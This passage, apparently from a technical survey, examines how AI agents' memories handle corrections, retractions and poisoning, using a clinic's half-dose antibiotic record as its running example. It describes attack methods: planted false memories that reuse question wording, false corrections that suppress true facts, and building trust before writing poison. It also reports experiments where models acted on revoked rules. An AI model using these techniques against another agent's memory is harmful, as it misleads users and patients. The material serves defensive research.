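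The person's authority also has limits. The clinic's pharmacist can decide that the clinic will stop using half doses, but that decision doesn't make the trial's analysis wrong. The agent should record the change as the pharmacist's decision, not as a finding about the drug.

A user's confirmation can even make a later correction harder if the agent stores a supplier's account number as the user's own statement, because this hides where the number came from. The record should name both the supplier who made the claim and the user who approved it.

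Systems also differ in how far one approval extends. In PerMIT, the user sees the exact value, its source and the original instruction, and can approve the value for one named tool. The agent can then reuse the value with that tool without asking again, which saves effort, but Jiang and colleagues note that the approval isn't tied to a purpose or a time. Louck's single-use authorization is safer for a dose, since a value that was right for one patient may be wrong for the next.

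When many users share a memory, a group can decide whether to overrule an entry. After one objection to a shared entry, PerMIT flags it, stops it from gaining further status and collects votes from the next users who need it. If one objection were enough to delete an entry, an attacker could remove good entries by objecting to everything. Jiang and colleagues use a panel of 31. Twenty votes in favor clear the entry, and twelve against remove it, because twenty in favor are then impossible. Until the panel decides, users can still use the entry if they confirm it for themselves.

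In simulations, panels whose reviewers tended to make the same mistakes were more likely both to accept poisoned entries and to throw out good ones. A panel of 31 agents that all run the same model may therefore be much less reliable than 31 independent reviewers.

### What TMA-NM leaves open

TMA-NM doesn't check whether a trusted source is wrong. Suppose the clinic's agent is about to prescribe half the dose, and the journal's site counts as a trusted tool. The monitor checks only for untrusted memories that pushed the agent towards this dose, finds none and allows the prescription. The blog post may be in the same store, but the monitor ignores it because it opposes the planned dose.

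Louck also makes elevation one-way. If two trusted sources vouch for an outside claim and one later withdraws its support, a designer would have to add a rule for rechecking the claim.

TMA-NM could handle corrections by treating the revocation of a record as a consequential action. The blog post could then revoke the half-dose record only with the support of two independent trusted sources or a fresh authorization from the user. But because the monitor lets a trusted source act alone, any trusted tool could revoke any record. To prevent this, a source acting alone should be able to revoke only its own claims.

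TMA-NM also protects actions but not answers. If a doctor asks the agent about the dose and then writes the prescription herself, the agent takes no action for the monitor to stop. Louck reports that untrusted memories still biased answers under every defense tested, including TMA-NM. The design relies on showing the source next to the claim, which helps only if the doctor considers it.

PerMIT goes further by hiding untrusted text from the main model. A second model with no access to tools searches the untrusted memories, and the main model sees only a placeholder until someone approves the text. This prevents a false blog post from biasing the main model before approval, but it also hides true corrections until then.

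### Changing how far to trust a source

So far, each source has kept the same rank, but a journal's provenance ceiling should come down if the journal is repeatedly wrong. *SuperLocalMemory* describes a memory that similarly adjusts its trust in the agents that write to it. An agent gains 0.01 of trust for a consistent entry and loses 0.02 for one that contradicts what the memory already holds. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete anything.

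An attacker can get around this by behaving well at first. In a simulated test, an agent behaved well for 100 operations and reached a score of 0.902. It then wrote false content for another 100 operations, which brought its score down to 0.249. The system eventually blocked the agent, but only after the agent had stored many false entries.

A long record also protects the attacker because, under the published formula, each gain or loss shrinks as a writer's history grows. If scores start at 1 and can't rise above it, a newcomer could make about 42 contradictory entries before being blocked, while a writer with 100 good entries could make about 84. An attacker who plants claims on new topics might avoid the penalty for contradiction altogether, because the memory would contain nothing to contradict.

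In Karunanidhi's system, no sender can raise its own rank. A score that rises with ordinary good behavior weakens that protection, because a sender can raise its rank by behaving well for long enough. A safer design would automatically lower a sender's maximum rank if it had a bad record, but require a person's approval to raise it.

Penalizing contradiction also penalizes the wrong source when the memory is mistaken. If the blog correctly reports that the half-dose trial has failed, it loses trust for contradicting the stored finding, while the journal loses none. It would be better to adjust the scores only after a withdrawal, independent evidence or an authorized person has settled the matter. Waiting would also stop an attacker from lowering a good source's rank with a stream of invented corrections.

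Even settled corrections need some interpretation. If every retraction counted against a journal, one that investigates complaints and retracts bad papers would rank below one that ignores them. An error that the source corrected itself should count against it less than one it refused to correct. Well-known journals also attract more scrutiny, so more of their errors are found. The fairest measure is probably the share of checked claims that turned out to be wrong, although the agent will often have too few checked claims to conclude much.

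A source that loses trust should still be able to withdraw its claims. SuperLocalMemory's block would stop a discredited writer from deleting its own false entries, which are the ones that most need removing. A designer can avoid this by blocking the writer's new claims while still accepting its withdrawals.

Lowering a writer's score doesn't automatically repair older records. SuperLocalMemory stores the writer's score at the time of writing with each entry, so anything the patient attacker wrote at 0.902 keeps that number after the attacker's score has collapsed. Each entry also names its writer, so a developer can find all of the attacker's entries and recheck them. A memory that weighs claims by their source could recalculate its odds with the new score, but only if it kept the separate messages behind each belief.

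## What to do with a correction from an untrusted source

The blog post about the half-dose trial can't revoke the clinic's record, but it is still useful evidence. Journals retract very few papers, so a report of a retraction makes it much more likely that a notice exists. The agent can use the post to decide where to look. It leaves the record as it is, opens the article on the journal's site and updates its memory only from what it finds there.

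The agent then doesn't have to judge whether the blogger is honest. Either way, it checks the same page, which the blogger doesn't control, so one malicious post can at most cause an unnecessary lookup.

### From a report to a checked status

The check has four steps:

1. **Identify the claim.** The agent finds the stored records that the report could be about. A vague post may fit several trials, and the agent then checks each of them.
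2. **Find who can settle it.** For a published trial, this is the journal or an official register of retractions. For a supplier's bank account, it is the supplier.
3. **Fetch the current status over a trusted channel.** This is the same lookup that confirms any withdrawal, starting from the identifier in the agent's own record.
4. **Record the result.** If the journal has retracted the article, the agent marks the record as revoked. If the article stands, the record stays active with a new check date. If the agent can't reach the journal or finds conflicting notices, it marks the claim as disputed.

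Suppose the blog accuses the trial's researchers of inventing patients, while the journal reports in its notice that they counted dropouts as cured. The agent revokes the record and stores the reason given in the notice. The notice gives it no further grounds to believe the accusation of fraud.

A language model's memory can't replace the lookup. Thelwall found that when models wrongly labeled a sound paper as retracted, they often generated a detailed fake retraction notice, including a journal and an identifier.

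Until the check is complete, the agent should store the post as a report: "A blog said on 2 May that the journal had retracted this trial; not checked." If it stored only "the trial was retracted", it could take that as fact in the next session, as the agent in Kwon's tests did with confidently worded memories. Kwon concludes that no decision should rest on a single memory, because only a second source helps the agent tell true from false.

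Software should start the check, because agents are bad at choosing what to verify. In the experiments in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, each agent inherited six memories and could look up the sources of two. One memory advised against a discount, but a later record had withdrawn that advice. The agents looked up this memory's source about one time in five, and in the first run 77% of their decisions followed the outdated advice. When the experimenter redirected one of the two lookups to this memory, the number of decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Showing agents the date of the latest source record did little to change what they checked. A report that names a particular claim gives the software a much more specific target.

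### What the registers provide

When a correction concerns a published paper, the best evidence is the notice on the publisher's own site. In its voluntary guidance, *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), the US standards body NISO recommends that publishers put "RETRACTED:" before a retracted paper's title and link the paper and the notice to each other, so that an agent that finds one can reach the other. If a publisher has to remove the text, for example under a court order, NISO recommends leaving a "tombstone" page with the title and authors.

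An agent that relies on hundreds of papers can check them against a register of retractions. Publishers register their articles' permanent identifiers (DOIs) with an organization called Crossref, and they can report retractions there too. Many retractions never reach Crossref this way, so in 2023 it bought the Retraction Watch database, whose staff collect notices from publishers' sites. Crossref's documentation page *Retraction Watch* describes two ways to use the data: querying Crossref's online service, which shows whether each entry came from the publisher or from Retraction Watch, or downloading the whole database, which Retraction Watch updates every working day. The database also lists reinstatements, in which a journal restores a paper it had retracted, so the agent may need to reactivate a record it had revoked.

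The database can preserve information that a publisher's site no longer shows. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) gives the example of ACM, a computing society that keeps removed articles in an archive closed to the public.

The registers often differ. Tesseract Academy's *Science has no Shepard's* (2026) counted 80,705 papers listed as retracted in the publishers' reports to Crossref, the Retraction Watch database, or both. Of these, 72% were in both, 20,458 were only in the publishers' reports, and 1,798 were only in Retraction Watch, so an agent should search both.

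Agreement across four registers was 19%. That figure overstates the problem because it includes about 40,000 retraction notices that OpenAlex had labeled as retracted papers. Without them, agreement was about 27%. Some registers also cover fewer fields than others, but *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* compared eleven databases only on papers they cover and still found low agreement.

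OpenAlex mistakenly labeled 94.5% of retraction notices as retracted, which could lead an agent to restore an error it had already corrected. Suppose the agent stores the journal's retraction notice as its evidence against the half-dose trial, then later checks that notice in OpenAlex. If the notice is labeled as retracted, the agent might conclude that the journal had taken back its retraction. OpenAlex is much more reliable for retracted papers themselves. Of the 20,779 that Tesseract Academy looked up there, only 22 lacked a retraction label.

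Other errors affect how an agent should search:

- **Wrong details.** Sebo and Sebo (2025), in *Assessing database accuracy for article retractions*, checked 35 retracted medical articles and found errors in the Retraction Watch entries for 16, mostly in authors' names, article types and publication years. PubMed had no errors, but it listed only 25 of the retractions, compared with 32 in Retraction Watch. An agent should therefore match papers by DOI and not by author and year.
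- **Wrong labels.** Tesseract Academy found an Elsevier paper whose status in Crossref's data was "retration". A program that searches for "retraction" would miss it, although the paper's title begins with "RETRACTED".
- **Wrong dates.** A user of Crossref's forum, in *[Crossmark] Different semantics for updated date between 2 major publishers*, describes a paper retracted in 2026 whose update date was its 2024 publication date. An agent that trusted this date would think the retraction was two years older than it was.
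- **Changing labels.** Salami (2025), in *Dataset tracking DOIs marked as retracted in Crossref as of April 2023*, identified 208 papers that had lost their retracted label in Crossref by July 2024. The agent should therefore store the register's name and the date of the check along with the status.

A publisher can also put false data into Crossref. *Detection of metadata manipulations* (2025) describes a journal whose records contained about 81,000 references added to inflate citation counts. The case didn't involve retractions, but publishers report those to Crossref too. The agent should therefore check the publisher's own notice before revoking a record because of a register entry.

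### When a check is worth its cost

Checking is usually the best response, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of reports are genuine, and that an agent loses 100 points for ignoring a genuine report, 50 for accepting a false one, and 2 for running a check, which always gives the right answer.

| Response | Expected cost if 10% are genuine | Expected cost if 1% are genuine |
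|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| Accept the report | 0.90 × 50 = 45 | 0.99 × 50 = 49.5 |
| Check | 2 | 2 |

With these losses, checking gives the lowest average loss when between 2% and 96% of reports are genuine. Below 2%, ignoring reports gives a lower average loss, so an attacker can get genuine corrections ignored by sending enough false ones.

Suppose the agent receives ten reports about ten different papers, and one is genuine. An attacker then sends 90 more false reports, ten about each of the nine sound papers, so that only 1% of the reports are genuine. Checking all 100 would mean a loss of 200, while ignoring them all would mean a loss of 100 from missing the one real retraction. An agent that decides report by report would stop checking and miss the real retraction.

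But the 100 reports cover only ten papers. If the agent checks each paper once, it spends 20 and has an answer for every report. One paper in ten has actually been retracted, the same share as before the flood, so the attacker gains nothing by repeating reports.

The result of a check has to expire. Otherwise an attacker could trigger a check the day before a real retraction, and the agent would dismiss every later report because it had already checked. If results last a week, a real retraction goes unnoticed for at most a week after the first genuine report. An agent can use a shorter period for claims that affect patients.

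The attacker could also spread the 90 false reports over 90 more papers. Checking each paper would again cost 200. For published papers, the agent can instead compare all its stored DOIs with the downloaded Retraction Watch file every day, which costs the same however many reports arrive. For other claims, it can postpone the check until it needs the claim for a task.

Limiting how much each sender can write also helps. *ADR-0052* (2026), a design document for the agent framework Trails, sets a default limit of ten new facts an hour for anonymous senders. But if all anonymous senders share one limit, an attacker can use it up and block a genuine report.

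The value of a check also depends on what the agent is about to do, because a check is worthwhile only if its result could change that action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address stored sixty days ago. The agent can use it unchecked for printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable.

Wang and colleagues also consider checks that sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stored dose has a 10% chance of being wrong and a check is right 95% of the time. On a common scale of harm, checking counts as 2 and declining to act counts as 10. Under their formula, the agent should act without checking if the harm from an error would be less than about 36, check if it would be between 36 and 1,320, and decline without checking if it would be higher. Even after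 a check finds the dose correct, there is still a 0.6% chance that it is wrong, and above 1,320 that risk is too high to justify acting.

In a simulated set of software tools, a system built on this method spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same information. It allowed 44% of actions, compared with 39% for the fixed policy, and neither allowed a harmful one.

### False corrections as an attack

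Most memory poisoning adds false facts, but a false correction can do harm by removing a true one, so a defense that only looks for bad new facts may miss it. *ADR-0052* lists this as a separate threat: one agent suppresses another's fact by giving a bogus reason for correcting it.

Suppose the clinic's agent has stored that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and a false message says the entry belongs to someone else. Before it checks, the agent could delete the record, suspend it (keep it but stop using it) or keep using it with a visible warning. If the report is false, the harm from each response depends on whether someone can undo the agent's next action:

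| Response | Reversible action, such as drafting a treatment plan | Irreversible action, such as giving an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | The draft omits the allergy, and so will later drafts | The patient may get penicillin, and the agent has no record to restore |
| Suspend | The draft omits the allergy until the check is complete | The patient may get penicillin if the agent acts before the check |
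| Warn | A doctor reads an unnecessary caveat | The patient is safe unless the caveat persuades someone to ignore the allergy |

Deleting the record is the worst response in both cases, and attaching a visible warning does the least harm. Suspending the record is dangerous when it is itself a safety warning.

If the report is true and the journal has retracted the half-dose trial, an agent that keeps using the finding with a warning attached may give patients too little antibiotic. The agent can accept this risk for the few seconds or minutes a lookup takes, as long as its actions are reversible. If an action is irreversible, the agent should leave the record unchanged and wait to act until it has checked the report.

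When a patient can't wait for the report to be checked, the agent should suggest an option that is safe whether the report is true or false, and leave the decision to a doctor. For example, the full dose works even if the half-dose trial was unsound, and an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin won't trigger a penicillin allergy if the patient has one.

If an agent holds actions until a claim is settled, an attacker can use claims to cause delays, especially when only a person can settle them. Checking each claim only once limits these delays but doesn't eliminate them.

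*ADR-0052* recommends holding corrections from low-trust agents in quarantine until a reviewer checks them. But it also releases quarantined items automatically if nobody objects within a waiting period, which is seven days in its example. If that rule covered corrections, an attacker's correction would be released whenever nobody read it in time. A correction should instead expire after the waiting period unless someone has confirmed it.

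### When the check doesn't settle the matter

A disputed record should contain the stored claim, the competing claim, who made each and what the agent has already checked. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes a system that keeps competing explanations and shows them all when the agent retrieves the memory. In its example, an online service times out several times. An agent that stores only "the service failed" may never try it again, while one that also stores "the service may be limiting requests" can retry and learn more. The system attaches a probability to each explanation, but a report from an unchecked blog post is safer to show without one, because repeating the report could otherwise raise its probability.

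Journals have a similar status for disputed papers, called an expression of concern, which warns readers of possible problems. According to NISO, the journal may later retract the paper, correct it, find that the concern was mistaken or out of date, or leave the notice in place because it can't resolve the problem. The agent should likewise set a date to review a disputed record, and accept that some disputes will never be resolved.

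An attacker may be satisfied with getting a true claim permanently labeled "disputed", so the label should require more than an unsupported post. A journal's expression of concern is enough, as is a calculation error that the agent has confirmed itself. If a blog says that a journal retracted a trial but the journal's page shows no retraction, the agent can log the post and leave the trial's record active.

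**No authority exists.** NISO points out that a journal and its publisher may both have closed without arranging for anyone to maintain the archive. Nobody can then issue a notice. The agent has to rely on independent evidence or an authorized person, as it would when overruling any trusted memory. If it has neither and the evidence for the dispute is good, it should keep the claim marked as disputed and use it only for reversible actions.

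**A retraction database can be wrong.** In 2016, a publisher accidentally republished a 2013 paper on mapping biological regions, then retracted the duplicate. The Retraction Watch database listed the original as retracted, so the reference manager Zotero warned a user that a sound article had been retracted. The user found the mistake by comparing the database with the publisher's notice, as described in *Correcting a Retractiona Watch error*, a 2026 thread on Zotero's forum. An agent can make the same comparison. If the database is wrong, the agent should keep its record of the paper active, note why it overrode the database and report the error.

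A register's mistake can also affect many papers at once. For about three months, OpenAlex labeled some 2,300 works as retracted when they had only received corrections or expressions of concern (Portenoy, 2024, *Retractions data update*). An agent that revoked records during those months would have to find and recheck them, which it could do only if it had logged which register it used.

**The source won't admit its error.** Retraction Watch's *When PubMed got it right, Elsevier got it wrong* (2025) describes eight papers on a contraceptive implant that the journal *Contraception* published in 1998 and 1999. An audit later found incorrect data from clinics in Indonesia. In a letter the journal printed in 2004, the investigators and the company that funded the studies concluded that the results were invalid and called for a retraction. PubMed marked the papers as retracted, but the journal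 did nothing until Retraction Watch asked about them, then retracted them in May 2025. The papers had received 329 citations since 2005.

An agent that checked only the journal's site would have treated the papers as sound for two decades. According to the publisher, Elsevier, PubMed had mistaken the letter for a retraction notice, so its label was formally wrong even though it gave readers the right warning. The agent could have avoided the problem by reading the letter, in which the investigators withdrew their findings. Such a withdrawal should be enough to revoke a finding, even if the journal hasn't acted. The agent must confirm that the investigators wrote it, and a letter in the journal itself is good evidence that they did.

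Often neither the authors nor the journal will admit an error. A source may withdraw its own claim, but that doesn't entitle it to overrule everyone else's evidence. If two independent trials show that half the dose doesn't work and the journal stands by its paper, the agent can revoke the paper's finding based on the trials. It should record that the journal disagrees, so that a later reader doesn't mistake the agent's decision for a retraction.

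## Making a correction take effect when memory is read

The clinic's agent has found the journal's notice and marked the half-dose record as revoked. A week later, a doctor asks which dose to prescribe. The answer depends on which records the memory system puts into the model's context window. The correction can still fail if the search misses it, or if the search returns it alongside the old claim and the model follows the old claim.

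Most memory systems search by similarity. They convert the question and each record into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They return the closest records, often ten or fifteen. "Half the usual dose cures this infection" closely matches the doctor's question, but "The journal retracted this article on 4 May" hardly matches it.

### When the search misses the correction

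A correction is harder to find if it refers to its subject by a different name. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested searches on 468 facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. When every statement used the full name, a plain similarity search put the current version first for 46% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the share fell to 11%. Matching names against a list of known subjects, both when storing statements and when reading questions, raised it to 83%.

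The agent should therefore name the drug, the infection and the article in full when it stores a correction. Putting the correction on the old record is safer still. If the half-dose record has a status field set to "revoked", the system will retrieve that status whenever it retrieves the record, however the journal worded its notice. The agent can keep the notice as separate evidence, but the correction should take effect even if the search misses the notice.

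A memory system can also lose a correction because of how it ranks sources. Karunanidhi's system, Aegis, ranks by source because its text screen let through all 360 plainly worded false memories. The screen checks a record's format, looks for passwords and other private data, matches known patterns of malicious instructions and sometimes uses a language model to judge the record. It outperformed two other detectors in a test on harmless sentences that contain words typical of attacks, wrongly flagging 3.5% compared with their 42.8%. But rejecting the false memories would require knowing the true answers.

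Aegis therefore tries to limit the damage at reading, by giving each record a score:

score = (similarity weight × similarity) + (trust weight × trust) + other terms

The other terms cover things such as the record's age. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the user's own conversations, so an untrusted record loses 0.7 times the trust weight. Karunanidhi tested two settings on the poisoned memory:

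| | Default setting | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trust weight | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Penalty for an untrusted record | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Extra similarity needed to overcome the penalty | 0.175 | 0.544 |
| Accuracy | 31.7% | 47.5% |

Without any source ranking, accuracy was 30%, so the default setting made almost no difference. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which made them 0.32 more similar to the questions than the true evidence was, enough to overcome the default penalty but not the higher one.

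The higher penalty is large enough to exclude untrusted records altogether. Similarity can add at most 0.45 to a score, and the penalty puts untrusted records 0.245 behind trusted ones. An untrusted record with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.405, while a trusted record with a similarity of only 0.4 scores 0.425. Any trusted record with a similarity above about 0.46 will outrank even a perfect match from an untrusted channel. A long history about one user may easily contain enough such records to fill all fifteen places.

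Karunanidhi built two more versions of the test to see how this affects honest content from untrusted channels. In one, nearly a fifth of the memory was harmless untrusted text, stored alongside the poison. The higher trust weight raised accuracy from 31.67% to 70.00%, but none of the harmless text contained an answer, so excluding it could only help. The other version had no poison, and the true evidence came from untrusted channels. There, the higher weight lowered accuracy from 85.83% to 4.17%, because the search no longer returned the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The model usually abstained, which is safer than answering wrongly but leaves the memory useless for these questions.

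That version is an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so a memory with a tenth of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about a tenth of its answers. Those losses could include accepted corrections. Suppose a stranger emails a correction and a pharmacist later confirms it. If the system still ranks it as a stranger's email, the correction may never reach the model, so the system has to include the confirmation in the ranking.

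Karunanidhi argues that no trust weight would work, because the attacker's advantage in similarity is about as large as the ordinary differences between records. The experiments covered only two weights, and a weight between them might have done better against this attack. But the attack was weak, since its false memories were written in a single attempt. An attacker who kept rewording them could probably match the questions more closely.

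As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many places untrusted content can take. A designer could, for example, reserve twelve of fifteen places for trusted records and three for untrusted ones. An attacker could then take at most three places, and trusted records could not push out all the untrusted ones. Karunanidhi did not build or test this design.

A quota of three would not have stopped the attack in the experiment, because the false memories took up only three of the fifteen places. In the first of the two extra versions, even with source ranking switched off, the search found true evidence for 99% of questions, yet accuracy was 31.67%. The model usually had the truth in its context and still failed to use it. Reserved places can help a correction reach the model, but the system also has to deal with the false claim next to it.

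Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, give another reason not to rely on the search alone. They tested 11 models and varied how often each received a helpful record and a poisoned one. They always raised the two rates equally, so it is unsurprising that correct answers and successful attacks both increased. But changing how the system handled suspect or conflicting records before the search could shift the attack's success rate substantially while barely changing accuracy on unpoisoned memories.

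### When the old claim wins

Similarity is a poor guide to which of two conflicting records is current. "The service runs on port 8000" and "The service runs on port 8080" differ by one digit. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared a small set of statements with later ones that contradicted or reworded them. On average, the contradictions were slightly more similar to the originals (0.81) than the rewordings were (0.80).

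Even when the system ranks the current record first, an old record further down can mislead the model. Murshed compared two memory designs that returned the same first record for every question, which was the current one 98.9% of the time. One design removed the outdated versions, while the other returned them lower in the list. The model Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly without the outdated versions and 32.7% with them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. When Murshed added the year to each statement, the gap disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM.

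Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, checked that the outdated claim itself, and not just the amount of text, causes the errors. They gave two models four numbered statements at a time and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. With the current statement and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated statement took the place of one unrelated statement, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the outdated answer.

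Part of this effect may come from what the models learned in training. In one example, the older statement correctly named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the "correction" named Thomas Kyd. Doubting that correction is reasonable. But an agent can have the same problem with a valid correction if its model learned of a finding in training but not of its retraction.

### Revoked records in five memory systems

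Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, LangMem and cognee) keep invalid records away from the agent. In eight of the nine scenarios, a new rule forbade something that an old rule had allowed, such as sending personal data to outside vendors. The ninth used a stored instruction to grant someone access. Shen and colleagues stored the old and new records and asked an ordinary question. They then gave the text of the search results to nine models and recorded how often each model chose the action that the new rule forbade.

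The systems failed at different points. When the new rule arrived as plain prose, cognee, LangMem and mem0 never recorded that it had replaced the old one. Zep marked the old rule as replaced in six of the nine scenarios but left the mark out of its search results, so an application could not filter by it. Graphiti marked the old rule in four scenarios and included the mark in its results, but it still returned the old rule.

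To measure the effect on agents, Shen and colleagues needed systems that returned a record with a confirmed revocation mark. They used Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its usual filter for expired records switched off, and wrote the marks themselves. Both systems returned the revoked record in every scenario and ranked it first. Shen and colleagues suggest that the old rules' more absolute wording made them match the questions better.

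Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%), but never did so with mem0's filter switched back on. Murshed found a similar problem in Graphiti using different data. Graphiti's default search put the current fact first for 34.7% of questions, compared with 83.3% when Murshed ranked the records Graphiti had classified as valid above the rest.

The 43.1% rate depends heavily on which scenarios were tested. It was 12.9% in the five scenarios where the agent's standing instructions forbade the action and 81.0% in the four where they didn't. Across models, the rate ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and more capable models were not reliably safer. These figures are good evidence that a revoked record can mislead any of the nine models, but they don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

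Shen and colleagues also tried several defenses on the same trials:

| Defense | When it acts | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 43.1% |
| An instruction telling the model to disregard superseded facts | After the search | 37.2% |
| An output filter that blocks actions against current policy | After the model chooses | 18.1% |
| A store filter that leaves revoked records out of the search | Before the model reads anything | 0% |

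The instruction had little effect because the model received only the text of the records, without their dates or revocation marks, so it couldn't reliably tell which rule to disregard. The output filter did better, but Shen and colleagues had given it the text of the revoked rules, an advantage that they say no real deployment would have.

The store filter's perfect score shows that the revoked records caused the unsafe actions. But the filter may not work without accurate marks, which most of the five systems failed to produce from plain prose.

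The filter also has to cover every read. In another experiment, three agents shared one Graphiti store. One acted, one reviewed the decision and one planned the next task. The reviewer queried the store with its own question and didn't see what the first agent had proposed. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 294 of 360 runs. The first agent had written nothing to memory, but both had received the same revoked record. With the filter on for all three agents, none chose the unsafe action.

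### Why checking the source is not enough

A retraction doesn't change where a record came from, so the half-dose finding will still pass a source check. Shen and colleagues point out that the revoked rules in their tests would also pass, because they were the organization's own records and no attacker wrote or altered them.

Ranking by source can even give a revoked record an advantage over the report of its retraction. Suppose Aegis stored the half-dose finding with a trust value of 0.7 and a blog's report of the retraction with a value of 0. Under the higher trust weight, the revoked finding would start 0.245 ahead of the report. Singh's ceiling would also let the finding count at the journal's full rank. When the agent reads a record, the system needs to check separately whether that record is still valid.

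### A guard between the agent and its memory

Not every memory system offers a filter for revoked records, so Shen and colleagues wrote a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system. It checks the search results in two stages:

1. **Marks.** The guard withholds every record that the memory system has marked as revoked.
2. **Conflicts.** It compares the remaining records in pairs. Two records conflict if they share enough of their main words and also differ in one of three ways: they contain opposite terms, they contain no numbers in common, or one has more negations than the other. The guard withholds the older record of a conflicting pair.

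It deletes nothing from the store and returns the withheld records separately, with the reasons, so the application can still report a conflict. It stops withholding records over conflicts once it has withheld 60% of the results, because that many apparent conflicts would suggest the test is faulty.

If the guard can't tell which record is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict. An earlier version decided by the order of the search results, which reflects similarity rather than age. On a system that supplied no dates, that version withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the rate of unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. Keeping both records leaves the model with a difficult choice, but doesn't hide the correct record.

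Where the memory system had marked the old record, the guard did exactly as well as the store filter, since both read the same mark. In the more useful test, the systems received the new rule as plain prose. On mem0, agents that used the guard took no unsafe actions in 810 trials per configuration, compared with 5 and 24 for the store filter. On Zep, where the store filter can't work, the guard reduced unsafe actions only from 364 to 315. Zep had split single rules into several records and revoked only some of those records.

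In the same test, the guard also withheld 22 of 132 current records, or one in six. Agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard than with no defense on both cognee (53 against 44) and Graphiti (83 against 81).

In a clinic, the guard could withhold records that are still current. "Adults need 500 mg twice a day" and "Children need 250 mg twice a day" share most of their words but contain different numbers, so the guard would treat them as conflicting and withhold the older one, although both are true. The structured records described earlier would help, because the system could compare the population, drug and dose separately.

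The guard can also miss a real correction. It compares only the records that the search returned, so it can't detect a conflict with a correction that the search missed. And if the journal withdraws the half-dose trial without publishing a new result, the guard may have no opposing statement about the dose to compare. The agent then depends on the revocation mark alone.

### Newer is not always current

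The guard's conflict stage assumes that the newer of two conflicting records is current, which can be wrong even without an attack. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) tested a memory on 130 facts about software whose values had changed. The memory answered 98.5% of questions correctly until it read the old statements a second time and treated them as new changes, which reduced its accuracy to 10.8%. A rule against restoring retired values brought accuracy back to 97.7%.

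That rule would also block a genuine return to an old value. As Yadav shows, an old document and a real reversal can look identical. If a memory receives value A, then B, then A again, the last message may be either, so no rule that uses only the values and their order can be right in both cases.

The clinic's agent might open a PDF of the half-dose trial that someone saved before the retraction, or the journal might reinstate the paper. The agent should leave the record revoked until it finds a reinstatement notice from the journal, however many old copies it reads, because the date on which it stored a copy doesn't show whether the finding still stands.

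An attacker can exploit the same assumption. Suppose the agent has stored "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and later reads a planted message that says "The patient is not allergic to penicillin." The two records share their main words and differ by one negation. If both have dates, the guard would withhold the true record because it is older. Shen and colleagues designed the guard for honest updates and did not test it against planted claims. The guard should prefer the newer record only when it comes from someone entitled to replace the older one, such as a journal correcting its own article.

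### The order of checks

The system can combine these defenses by checking status first, then conflict, source, and relevance, in that order. It first needs to search broadly for possible records, and it should apply all four checks before choosing the ten or fifteen that the model will read. Otherwise revoked and duplicate records may take the place of current ones.

**Status.** The system must remove revoked and expired records first, because a revoked record from a trusted source, such as a respected journal, can do well on every later check and may match the question better than any other record. *PACMI* (2026) describes a milder approach, in which an outdated record becomes less eligible for questions about the present but keeps its text as history. If this only lowers the record's rank, the system could still retrieve it when it matches the question closely enough, just as the false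 memories in Aegis overcame the default penalty.

To answer a doctor's question about the past, such as why the clinic prescribed half doses in April, the agent needs the revoked record and its status. For questions about the present, it should leave the old finding out. In another of Yadav's tests, a small model answered 95.4% of questions correctly when it saw only the current value, but 84.6% when the context said the value "was A; is now B". If the agent has to mention the retraction, it can name the article without repeating the finding.

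**Conflict.** The system looks for incompatible claims among the remaining records. If a source has replaced its own claim, the system uses the new version. Otherwise it keeps both claims, labels the conflict and starts a lookup if the claim matters to the task. This check should come before any filter on sources, because the filter could remove the only sign of a problem. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), for example, describes a filter that uses a language model to discard unsafe memories. Unverifiable claims from untrusted sources count against a memory. In the clinic example, this filter might discard the blog's report of a retraction before the agent looks for the retraction notice.

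**Source.** The system then decides what each record may be used for. *SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this with fixed permissions instead of a ranking penalty. A claim from a web page can be used to report what the page said, but not as the user's own preference, rule or permission. With GPT-5.6-terra, this reduced successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.6%, while the agent correctly recalled 86.3% of what users had asked it to remember. A strict version of Louck's rules, which withheld everything derived from outside content, stopped about as many attacks but left recall at 9.6%.

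Such permissions don't show whether a claim is true, and Li and colleagues say their system isn't meant to handle plain false facts.

SAFE-Mem applies its permissions before it looks for conflicts. When two claims conflict, it favors the claim from the source with more authority, and if the sources have equal authority, it marks both claims as contested. In the clinic, it would favor the journal's finding over the blog's report, which is reasonable only if the system has already checked that the journal still stands by the finding.

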